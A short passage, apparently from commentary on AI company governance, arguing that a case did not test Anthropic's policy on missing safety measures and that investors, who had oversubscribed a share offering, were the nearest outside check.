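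The case did not test what happens when required measures are missing, because no missing measure would have forced Anthropic to stop under the policy. Investors were the nearest thing to an outside check, and they had already ordered more shares than the company was offering.
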